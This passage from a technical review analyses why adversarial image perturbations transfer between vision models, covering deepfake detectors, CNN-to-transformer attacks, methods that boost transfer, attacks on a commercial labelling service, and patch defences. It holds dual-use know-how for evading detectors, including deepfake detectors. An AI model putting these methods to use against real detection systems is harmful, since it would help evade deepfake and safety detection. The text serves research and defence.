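### Shared training data and pretraining

Some vulnerable directions can be computed from the data without any network. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3 and used the difference to shift each digit towards the other class. With a shift of length 4, people could still read the digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The shift reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

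The method used no model's gradient, so these failures must come from how each model responds to the difference between the classes. The convolutional network was much more resistant, which suggests that architecture affects how strongly a model depends on this direction. Averages of digits are unusually informative because the digits are centred and of similar size. The average photograph of a dog is a blur, so the same method probably explains less about ordinary photographs.

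For modern networks, the best evidence on shared data comes from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026). A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated and, unlike an object detector, doesn't produce boxes. The study used 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (three convolutional and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images.

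Mamede and colleagues used each of 60 detectors as a surrogate to perturb 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 surrogate–target pairs for each of two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. CW–EOT keeps a perturbation effective under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and pushes the image past the surrogate's decision threshold by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate itself. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded in 7.2% of cases on average and CW–EOT in 19.5%.

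To separate the causes, the study compared pairs of networks that shared one property with pairs that didn't, while keeping the other measured properties the same. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
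| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. The broad family mattered much less than the exact backbone, and pretraining mattered more than family in both attacks. Different architectures therefore don't rule out transfer, and sharing a starting task can make it much more likely. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between detectors, but they didn't measure gradients.

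The effect of the backbone may partly be an effect of pretraining. Two detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining start from the same parameters, which is the case in 40 of the 90 comparisons behind the backbone figure. The figure therefore combines the effect of sharing a design with that of sharing a starting point. Telling these effects apart would require separately pretrained copies of each backbone.

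The measured effect of training data could be too low, because all 60 detectors used the same authentic images and only the manipulated ones differed. It could also be too high for CW–EOT. A detector trained on one kind of manipulation misses many images of other kinds. If the surrogate already classifies such an image as authentic by a sufficient margin, the attack's loss is zero and the image hardly changes. A target that recognises the manipulation will then still recognise it, and the attack counts as a failure. This would happen less often between surrogates and targets with the same training data, because they recognise more of the same images.

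Overlapping training data also didn't always lead to strong transfer. CW–EOT attacks succeeded 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on all four kinds of manipulation and those trained only on swapped faces, re-enacted faces or entirely synthetic faces. The rate was 13% to 14% for those trained only on edited faces, although the larger training set included the edited faces too. Each of the 60 detectors was trained only once, so the study doesn't measure how much these figures would change with another random seed.

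The detectors were still vulnerable despite the low averages. Mamede and colleagues also counted the images for which at least one surrogate produced a successful perturbation, excluding surrogates with the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. With both attacks available, this was 64.5% of images on average. An attacker would need feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use, so this isn't a realistic success rate for one attempt. The result does show that detectors with different backbones and training sets still share many weaknesses, though some of these pairs had the same pretraining.

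The training objective can also affect alignment when the data stay the same. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) trained some classifiers with an extra loss term that kept the internal representations of different classes mixed together. When they plotted the gradients of pairs of models in two dimensions, the gradients of two ordinary models formed shared clusters, but those of two models trained with the extra term did not. The plots suggest that shared data alone don't guarantee aligned gradients, though they are weaker evidence than measured cosines because the plotting method can distort distances.

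### When two fooled networks make the same mistake

If an attack makes a surrogate classify a dog as a cat, a second network might also classify it as a cat, or it might classify it as a horse. The same mistake suggests that the perturbation added evidence for the cat class that both networks use. The linear explanation predicts this when both networks have similar weights for each class, and the feature explanation predicts it when both have learned the same faint patterns. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on classifiers provide good evidence of this kind, because an attack counted as successful only if the new network output the chosen wrong class.

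When two networks make different mistakes on the same adversarial example, the result is harder to explain by a single shared linear classifier. The networks may share only the part of the gradient that lowers the score for "dog", after which each outputs the class with its next-highest score. They may also have learned the same pattern but associated it with different classes. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that the same mistake was more common, but that different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every perturbation size. They attribute the different mistakes to networks using the same non-robust features in different ways.

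The deepfake study can't show whether networks share features, because its detectors can make only one kind of error on a manipulated image. Hidden objects don't show this either. If two object detectors miss a bottle, there is no wrong label to compare, and the unfamiliar background alone might have caused both misses. False detections would be strong evidence of shared features if a pattern made with one detector caused a second detector to report the same nonexistent object in the same place, and a scrambled version of the pattern did not.

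### Could shared backgrounds cause transfer?

Detectors trained on COCO learn from the same pairings of objects and scenes, and many of their backbones are pretrained on ImageNet. They could therefore learn to use the same background patterns as evidence for an object. If they do, an optimised background would lower the object's score in several detectors by weakening those patterns or adding patterns typical of scenes without the object.

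The experiments described above don't test this explanation because they didn't vary the pairing of object and scene. Mamede and colleagues came closest by changing the training data, but they changed the kind of manipulation, not the background. Li and colleagues' faint patches barely transferred between single-stage and two-stage detectors, although both types were trained on COCO. Common pairings may therefore contribute to transfer, but they evidently don't guarantee it.

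A direct test could start with cut-out objects and a separate collection of background scenes. In one training set, bottles would usually appear in kitchens and boats in harbours, and in another these pairings would be swapped. Both sets would contain the same objects and scenes in equal numbers, with the same cut edges, so only the pairings would differ. Researchers would train several detectors of at least two architectures on each set, starting from random parameters rather than ImageNet pretraining, because ImageNet photographs contain their own pairings of objects and scenes.

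They would then place new objects in every scene equally often and optimise faint background perturbations against each detector, with a fixed budget and no early stopping. If shared pairings cause transfer, these attacks should transfer better between detectors trained on the same set than between detectors trained on different sets, and the gradients in the background should be better aligned. As a control, perturbations confined to the object should transfer about equally well in both cases, because all the detectors have learned from the same objects.

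## Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, and methods that increase it

A plain attack on a convolutional network rarely fools a vision transformer trained on the same photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested dozens of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the plain iterated attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the convolutional network VGG-16 36.5%, and the transformer ViT only 7.5%. The strongest method in the benchmark fooled ViT 90.6% of the time with the same surrogate and budget. The two families therefore share many weaknesses, but following the surrogate's raw gradient is a poor way to find them.

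### What could turn the gradients apart

A convolution applies the same weights to every image, while attention computes its weights from the image. The output of attention at location i is Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information at location j and aᵢⱼ is the weight it receives. By the product rule, a small change to the image changes this output by

Σ (aᵢⱼ · Δvⱼ + vⱼ · Δaᵢⱼ)

Suppose two locations hold the values 1 and 3 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 1.8. Raising the second value by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the output. Moving 0.02 of the weight from the first location to the second also adds 0.04, without changing either value. A convolution's weights are fixed, so its gradient has no term for changes in the weights.

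ViT-B/16, a common version of ViT, also cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same linear map to each. If a pattern moves by 8 pixels, it straddles two squares and can have a quite different effect. When a convolution moves one pixel at a time, its output shifts along with the pattern, although later layers with larger strides weaken this property.

ResNets and transformers also normalise features differently. ResNets use batch normalisation, which at test time rescales features by constants stored during training. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales the features at each location by their own mean and spread, so doubling all the features at one location has almost no effect on the output and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Both families have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, but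 in a transformer they bypass attention rather than convolutions.

The networks may also respond to different image frequencies, that is, to coarser or finer patterns. Patterns of different frequency are perpendicular. On four pixels, for example, the coarse pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and the fine pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If one network responded only to coarse patterns and another only to fine ones, their gradients would be perpendicular too. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, found that classifiers trained to recognise AI-generated images are sensitive to different frequencies. But those classifiers differ in training as well as architecture, so the difference in sensitivity can't be attributed to the network family.

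Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, attribute poor transfer to convolutional networks' reliance on local texture, which transformers may not share. Their attack trains an image generator with attention maps from one convolutional network and one transformer, so that the generator perturbs the regions important to both. However, two networks can be sensitive to the same region and still have different gradient directions. For example, the gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) involve the same two pixels but are perpendicular.

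### Transfer in both directions

Comparing the two directions fairly requires the same attack and budget. Ma and colleagues used a plain iterated attack with 20 steps and a budget of 4/255 in both directions. The table gives the target's error rate. Where surrogate and target have the same name, they are separately trained copies.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
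|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 43.5% | 36.1% | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 27.5% | 33.5% | 51.8% | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 19.7% | 21.8% | 21.5% | 51.3% | 21.2% |

Transfer between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 was almost equal in the two directions, at 18.9% and 19.7%. This fits the first-order argument, since the two networks' input gradients had similar average lengths on clean images, 0.056 and 0.060. The experiment had no random-noise control, so some of these errors may come from images that the networks would have misclassified after any change.

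Attacks made with ViT-B/16 transferred no better to Swin, another transformer, than to VGG19, a convolutional network. "Transformer" is evidently too broad a category to predict transfer. In the deepfake study, too, sharing an exact backbone mattered much more than sharing a family.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes attacks designed for transformers. One of them, token gradient regularisation, reduces extreme gradient values inside ViT. At 16/255, it fooled VGG-16 in 80.3% of cases, Swin in 75.1%, the transformer PiT in 61.3% and ResNet-50 in 57.9%. VGG-16, a convolutional network, was the easiest target, so differences in robustness between targets can outweigh the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. These rates look far higher than the 7.5% from ResNet-50 to ViT, but the benchmark has no plain attack made with ViT for comparison.

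Some claims of transfer between families concern the technique for making patches rather than the images themselves. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report that patches fooled four transformers in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases, and conclude that patches transfer from convolutional networks. However, they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer, and their loss is the probability that the transformer assigns to "person". They appear to have optimised each patch on the transformer it was tested on, which would make these white-box results.

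### Methods that start from one surrogate

The table gives success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Most of the methods listed below momentum build on it.

| Method | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
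| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Shifted copies | 97.8% | 57.9% | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| Skip connections favoured | 100.0% | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Smoothed backpropagation | 96.2% | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| Important features | 98.0% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| Model alignment | 96.0% | 95.8% | 83.5% | 38.4% | 70.9% |
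| Search for flat maxima (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Many random transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other network. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits, because later steps exploit details of ResNet-50's loss that other networks don't share. The ten-step attack may also change the image less. Each step changes a pixel value by 1.6/255, so the net change reaches the cap of 16/255 only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If three go the other way, the net change is 6.4/255.

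Momentum addresses both problems by accumulating gradients from earlier steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ]

Here g is the accumulated gradient and μ controls how much of it carries over. With μ = 1, successive scaled gradients of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) add up to (1, 0), so the component that keeps its sign grows and the one that reverses cancels out.

Momentum therefore also makes the perturbation larger under the same cap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, measured image quality after 23 transfer attacks and a plain iterated attack. PSNR was 28.1 decibels for the plain attack and 24.9 for momentum, which correspond to typical changes of about 10 and 15 brightness levels. Some of momentum's advantage could come from this extra size rather than from a better direction.

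Random resizing can also improve the perturbation's direction. This method, called DI, resizes the image and pads it with blank borders before computing each gradient. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DI and the plain attack both changed pixels by about 10 levels. For examples made on ResNet-50, DI raised the success rate from 72.7% to 99.1% against VGG19 and from 21.2% to 36.9% against ViT-B/16.

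An attacker can also average the gradients over several altered copies of the image:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(Tᵢ(x))

Each Tᵢ resizes, shifts or otherwise transforms the image. Gradient components that depend on the exact position of each pixel vary between copies and partly cancel, while those that stay similar across copies add up. For shifted copies, one shortcut is to compute a single gradient and blur it. The strongest method in the table combines many random transformations.

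Optimizing a universal background pattern involves similar averaging, because each step combines gradients from a batch of different photographs. This may have helped Lian and colleagues' patterns transfer between detector types, although the faint patches that hardly transferred also had a much smaller perturbation budget.

Other methods look for a point where the loss is high and nearly level, since a narrow peak on the surrogate may not exist on the target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that steep loss can surround a small level area, so checking only for small gradients nearby can be misleading. Their method penalises both the size of nearby gradients and differences in the loss.

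### Changing what the surrogate passes back

The attacker can also change the surrogate's gradient calculation while leaving its predictions the same. A block with a skip connection computes z + f(z), so its derivative is 1 + f′. One method multiplies f′ by a factor γ below 1 during backpropagation, which gives more weight to the skip connection:

1 + γ · f′

Suppose three blocks in a row each have f′ = 0.5. The derivative through all three is 1.5³ = 3.375, and the path that uses only skip connections contributes 1, or 30% of it. Multiplying each f′ by γ = 0.5 reduces the total to 1.25³ = 1.95 and raises that share to 51%. If the skipped layers are more specific to the surrogate, this should reduce overfitting to it. The method raised success against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 73.2%, but against ViT only from 14.5% to 18.9%.

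The same idea applies to activation functions. ReLU, the activation in ResNets, replaces negative values with zero, so no gradient passes through an inactive unit. "Smoothed backpropagation" in the table replaces ReLU's derivative with that of a smoother function. It also spreads the gradient across the inputs of pooling layers, which normally pass it only to the largest input. Adversarial examples made with the resulting gradient are much better at fooling other networks, even though it isn't the true gradient of ResNet-50's loss.

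For transformers, one attack ignores the gradient through the attention weights. This removes the term vⱼ · Δaᵢⱼ from the earlier formula and keeps only the effect of changing the values. The attack also perturbs a random selection of patches at each step. It fooled ResNet-50 in 47.3% of cases when ViT was the surrogate.

Feature-level attacks replace the loss on the network's final output with a loss on an intermediate layer. Zhu and colleagues write the attack's gradient as Σ λᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂x, where hᵢ is the value of the i-th feature and the weight λᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that feature. An ordinary attack recalculates the weights at each step, and they become increasingly specific to the surrogate. The "important features" method calculates them once, from unperturbed images, and holds them fixed.

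Fixed feature weights can make an attack weaker on its surrogate but stronger on other classifiers. With a budget of 8/255, Zhu and colleagues reduced the surrogate's average accuracy to 0.210 with momentum and to 0.280 with fixed weights. On another classifier, DRCT, accuracy was 0.517 with momentum and 0.404 with fixed weights. But on a third, RINE, momentum was slightly more effective, with an accuracy of 0.386 compared with 0.399.

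Transfer also depends on the choice of layer. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer of ResNet-50 worked best and the last layer much worse, perhaps because the last layer is more specific to the model. An attack that maximised the difference between features without considering their importance did worse than the plain attack on most targets.

### Fine-tuning the surrogate toward another network

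Model alignment, the method of Ma and colleagues, changes the surrogate's parameters θ before the attack begins:

θ ← θ − η · ∇D(surrogate's output, witness's output)

The witness is a second network, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' class probabilities, and η is the step size. Fine-tuning lasts one pass through the ordinary training data so that the surrogate doesn't copy the witness too closely.

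Transformer witnesses were not consistently better than a convolutional one for fooling transformers, which suggests that the method does not work mainly by copying the witness's features. Perturbations made with ViT-B/16 fooled a second ViT-B/16 in 51.3% of cases at 4/255. The rate rose by 21.9 points with another ViT-B/16 as the witness, 29.2 points with a ResNet-50, and 34.7 points with ViT-T/16, a much smaller transformer.

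In the opposite direction, aligning ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 reduced success against another ResNet-50 from 61.5% to 42.1% and didn't increase it against ViT-B/16. Ma and colleagues suggest that transformers can imitate convolutional networks more easily than the reverse. They also found that smaller witnesses generally worked better, and suggest this is because smaller networks have less capacity to learn features people can't see.

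As with ResNet-50, smoothing may explain much of the gain. Aligning ViT-B/16 with a ViT-T/16 reduced the length of its input gradient from 0.060 to 0.029 on clean images and from 0.184 to 0.055 on attacked ones. A surrogate can produce better attacks even after becoming less like its target. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, replacing ReLU with a smoother function and rescaling the blocks of the surrogate, ResNet-50, reduced its accuracy on the selected images from 100% to 34.9%. Its outputs moved further from those of the target, DenseNet-121, but the attack's success rate rose from 79.6% to 99.5%.

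### Ensembles of surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can average their losses, and therefore their gradients. Other versions average the raw class scores or the probabilities instead. Suppose two surrogates and a target have these gradients:

g₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)

g₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0)

gₜ = (1, 0, 0, 1)

All three vectors share the first component, and each has one of its own. Each surrogate has a cosine of 0.50 with the target. Averaging the surrogates keeps the shared component and halves the components unique to each surrogate, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises the cosine with the target to 0.58.

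With n surrogates, if each network's private component is c times as long as the shared one and all the private components are perpendicular, the cosine is

1 / √[(1 + c²/n)(1 + c²)]

For c = 2.5, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.14, about the alignment that Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured between ResNet-18 and VGG16. Two surrogates give 0.18, four give 0.23 and sixteen give 0.31. Adding more surrogates cannot raise the cosine above 0.37, because the target's private component remains unknown. For a background attack, the shared component must also lie in the background, or the mask removes it.

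Real surrogates may share components that the target lacks, and averaging preserves those components too. Ma and colleagues compared a single ResNet-50, a pair of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, and a group of two such pairs.

| Surrogates | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet | 64.9% | 49.6% | 22.6% | 29.0% |
| Two ResNets | 75.9% | 60.1% | 10.9% | 27.1% |
| Four ResNets | 93.0% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 41.8% |

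Adding ResNets steadily improved the attacks on convolutional targets but halved success against ViT-B/16. The toy model can explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. Part of the decline could be due to the test images, which Ma and colleagues selected separately for each combination of source and target.

Attacks made with more varied surrogates transferred better to transformers. Wang and colleagues compared ResNet-50 alone with an average of four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). With momentum, averaging raised the success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin. The contrast with the ResNet ensembles suggests that the variety of surrogates matters more than their number, although the two studies used different targets and settings.

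Wang and colleagues' results mostly contradict their conclusion that equal weighting is inferior to methods that adjust each surrogate's weight or reduce conflicts between gradients. Averaged over the four transformers, equal weighting succeeded in 54.4% of cases, and four other, more elaborate methods succeeded in 39.7% to 55.3%. Only one of the four did better than equal weighting, by 0.9 percentage points.

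### How fair comparisons changed the rankings

New methods often look better because they use more computation. Several later attacks average over multiple copies of the image at each step, but their inventors compared them with resizing on a single copy. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, a 2021 method called variance tuning succeeded in 68.62% of cases with 20 copies. Resizing succeeded in 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20. Resizing was the oldest of the five input-augmentation methods they compared, and it was the best when all five used the same number of copies.

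They attribute this to the diversity of the resized copies, which they measure by the average change in the predicted class's score. The change was 0.23 for resizing, 0.0017 for shifting, and −0.035 for Admix, which mixes in other images and transferred worst. A negative change also indicates diversity, and Admix's was about 20 times as large in magnitude as the change for shifting. Their suggestion that Admix damages the image's content therefore fits the measurement better than a lack of diversity does.

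Wang and colleagues found the same problem among attacks that modify the gradient. Several newer ones, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, did worse than variance tuning. Even this benchmark isn't fully equal, because it fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed at each step. The strongest methods may lead partly because they use more computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, since rounding the pixel values can weaken an attack.

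The two benchmarks also disagree sharply. At the same budget, the "important features" attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT in 12.6% of cases in the 2026 benchmark and in 61.8% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Shifted copies hardly improved on momentum in the 2026 benchmark but came second among the augmentation methods in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Those tests used 50 steps instead of 10 for these attacks, and ViT misclassified 5.3% of their images without any attack. The networks' parameters may also differ, as newer published versions of ResNet are more robust. A success rate therefore depends on the test settings as well as the method, and a difference of a few percentage points between papers means little.

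### Why a chosen wrong answer transfers less well

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose. Suppose the target model scores an image 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 4 for "cat", and the attacker wants "cat". A transferred perturbation lowers "dog" to 7 and raises "cat" to 5. The model now outputs "wolf", so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. Lowering the score for "dog" was enough to cause an error, but for a targeted attack to transfer, a perturbation that raises "cat" above every other class on the surrogate must do the same on the target.

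In tests by Wang and colleagues, targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones, even with 300 steps instead of 10 and the same budget. For targeted attacks, the success rate of the strongest untargeted method fell from 98.8% to 19.7% against VGG-16 and from 90.6% to 13.0% against ViT. The equal-weight ensemble of four convolutional networks had fooled ViT in 32.2% of cases with untargeted attacks, but it never produced the chosen class.

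Targeted attacks can still transfer between families. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, made ViT give the chosen answer in 41.5% of cases and Swin in 84.3%. Wang and colleagues describe another method, Everywhere Attack, as the state of the art for targeted attacks that transform the input. But in their results, L2T did better on every undefended target, even though it was designed for untargeted attacks.

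Hiding an object from a detector is closer to an untargeted attack, because the attacker only has to lower the object's score below the threshold. Making a detector report a chosen object in an empty part of the background is a targeted attack, so it should transfer less well, as targeted attacks on classifiers do.

### Commercial systems

The architecture and training data of a commercial model are usually secret, so an attacker can't choose a surrogate from the same family. Zhao and colleagues tested perturbations made with ResNet-50 on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, at 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the service's top label changed. The plain iterated attack succeeded in 55% of cases, momentum in 61%, random resizing in 65% and the "important features" method in 74%. GAPF, a trained network that generates perturbations directly, had the highest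 success rate, at 94%.

Each figure comes from 100 images, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points for rates near 60%, and the difference between momentum and the plain attack could be due to chance. The service can also replace one reasonable label with another, such as "dog" with a breed name, and no test with random noise measured how often this happens. Google can change the model behind the service, so the results apply only to the version running at the time.

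Google Cloud Vision assigns labels to images, whereas multimodal models take images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. An attacker might use an open image encoder such as CLIP as a surrogate for a multimodal model. CLIP places images and their captions close together in a shared space, and Wang and colleagues say this kind of space helps attacks transfer between vision-language models. But it doesn't guarantee transfer to every image model. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks transferred poorly between CLIP-based and convolutional classifiers of AI-generated images.

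## Defences against background attacks and transferred attacks

A transferred background attack works only if the target detector responds to background pixels, the adversarial pixels reach it intact, and its gradients partly align with the surrogate's. Most defences try to remove one of these conditions, while others only try to detect the attack. The most demanding test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against it.

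### Training detectors to rely less on the background

For a small perturbation, the damage from a background attack is proportional to ‖M ⊙ gₜ‖, the length of the background part of the target's gradient. Training that shortens this part should weaken both white-box and transferred attacks, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A developer could add a penalty to the training loss:

L_train = L + λ · ‖M ⊙ ∇L‖²

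In the earlier example, the gradient was (0.3, −0.02, 0.1) and the first value belonged to the object. The penalty excludes the 0.3 and adds λ × (0.02² + 0.1²), or 0.0104λ. Saha and colleagues reported that YOLOv2 became more robust to their corner patches when they limited its use of context during training, and also when they narrowed its receptive field.

Another approach is to change the training images so that the background no longer predicts the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M eight times on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, each time with one kind of alteration. They also trained a baseline with no altered images. The table gives results for six of these nine models on 990 held-out photographs. The last column is the share of average precision that remained when the test images had new natural backgrounds.

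| Images added in training | Missed objects per original image | Change in number of boxes | Average precision kept on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | – | 34.6% |
| Natural backgrounds | 0.101 | +36.1% | 38.5% |
| Plain colour | 0.105 | +21.9% | 35.5% |
| Gradient | 0.100 | +23.1% | 35.8% |
| Noise | 0.096 | +23.0% | 35.5% |
| Rotated objects | 0.101 | +29.2% | 34.8% |

Retraining with natural backgrounds helped only slightly on new backgrounds, whereas retraining with rotated objects raised the share of average precision kept on rotated objects from 59.4% to 82.3%. Dependence on the background seems harder to reduce by retraining, at least when altered images make up only 9% of the training set.

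On the original images, average precision rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't harm ordinary performance. But for all nine models, average precision and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1. This suggests that the precision figure doesn't penalise false detections. The retrained models also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, so they may simply have become less strict.

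They also report that training with natural backgrounds improved robustness to other kinds of change by 11.3 percentage points. But that figure compares the retrained model's average over four kinds of change with the baseline's average over five, including the background change, on which the baseline did worst. Over the same four kinds, the retrained model averages 88.0% and the baseline 87.2%, a difference of 0.8 points.

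Zlotnikov and colleagues tried no optimised attack on the retrained models, so the results don't cover the worst backgrounds an attacker could find.

A detector that ignores context could also do worse on small, blurred or half-hidden objects, which the surroundings help to identify. *ContextShift* supports this for small objects. On noise backgrounds, the share of small objects with a candidate box fell by 22.0%, compared with 8.4% for objects of all sizes. On plain colour, the falls were 9.1% and 2.8%. These figures come from detectors that had learned to use context, so they don't show how well a detector could find small objects after learning to do without it. The retraining results aren't broken down by size, so a better average could hide a loss on small objects.

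### Finding and removing hostile patches

A defence can also clean the image before the detector receives it. Segment and Complete (2022) uses a segmentation network to mark the pixels of a patch, completes the patch's outline and removes the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Segment and Complete with ten other defences, using 94 types of patch that were optimised against 11 undefended detectors and placed on people.

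Without a defence, the average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100. Segment and Complete raised it to 60.9. NutNet did best, at 76.5. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, to find blocks that look unfamiliar. PAD, which relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model, reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image.

Defences that learn what patches look like can fail on unfamiliar ones. Against one set of patches designed to look like natural pictures, average precision was 73.48 without a defence and 73.47 with Segment and Complete. Retraining Segment and Complete on a wider range of patches raised its average precision from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak, a patch type absent from the new training set. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same patches.

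The defences found larger patches more reliably, but they were worse at restoring the detection of people when the patches were larger. This is probably because a large patch on a person hides much of the person, and removing it doesn't bring back what was underneath. A patch in the background wouldn't cause this problem.

Adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete, while PAD remained largely effective. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimising through its complex segmentation model. Two other defences rely on properties of the patch. Zmask detects unusually strong feature activations, and Jedi detects image regions with high entropy. Zheng and colleagues attribute the resistance of these defences to the fact that removing such properties to evade them also makes the patch less able to fool the detector.

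Certified defences prove that no patch within stated limits can succeed. ObjectSeeker's proof, for example, covers only patches up to a given number and size, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, tested ObjectSeeker on images, most of which contained several patches. Under one attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 0.510 without a defence to 0.184 with ObjectSeeker.

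DisPatch replaces suspicious regions with repainted pixels instead of deleting them. It divides the image into a 32 by 32 checkerboard. A diffusion model repaints the black squares using the white ones as context, then the white squares using the black ones. DisPatch then measures how much each pixel has changed, smooths these differences and sorts the pixels into two groups. It keeps the original pixels in the group that changed less and uses the repainted ones in the other.

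Across three detectors and three attacks that hide people, DisPatch raised mAP from 0.686 to 0.893. On clean images, mAP rose from 0.939 to 0.951, while average recall fell from 0.718 to 0.705. Processing took 0.32 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car but acceptable for recorded video. The patches in these tests were on the people themselves. A separate test used 873 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches designed to cause false detections. When any false class counted as a success for the attack, DisPatch reduced the attacks' success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%.

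Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which rewarded patches that stayed the same after repainting. These patches were harder to find but much less harmful. At the strongest setting, an undefended YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.857, compared with 0.498 under the original attack. DisPatch raised the mAP from 0.857 to 0.904. However, the attack loss was computed on the undefended detector. A stronger test would optimise the patch against the detector's output on the repainted image, averaged over many random repaintings.

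### When the whole background is hostile

The patterns of Lian and colleagues fill the entire background, so DisPatch would have no normal surroundings from which to repaint it. Every background square in its checkerboard would be surrounded by more of the pattern, which the diffusion model might continue. The patterns are also smooth and therefore probably easy to reproduce, while an object with fine details may change more. DisPatch could then keep the pattern and repaint the object. Ma and colleagues didn't test this situation, so these are predictions from how the method works.

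Removing the whole background would be more promising. A defence that cut out the object perfectly and placed it on plain grey would eliminate the effect of the optimisation, leaving only the effect of losing the normal scene. In *ContextShift*, plain-coloured backgrounds increased misses by an average of 13%, and a detector trained on cut-out objects might do better.

The defence needs a segmentation network to find the object's outline in the attacked image, and an attacker can fool that network too. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, perturbed driving scenes to fool a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The same images reduced the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same type of backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5 out of 100. These perturbations covered the objects as well as the background, so a background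 attack might do less damage.

### Training networks to have different gradients

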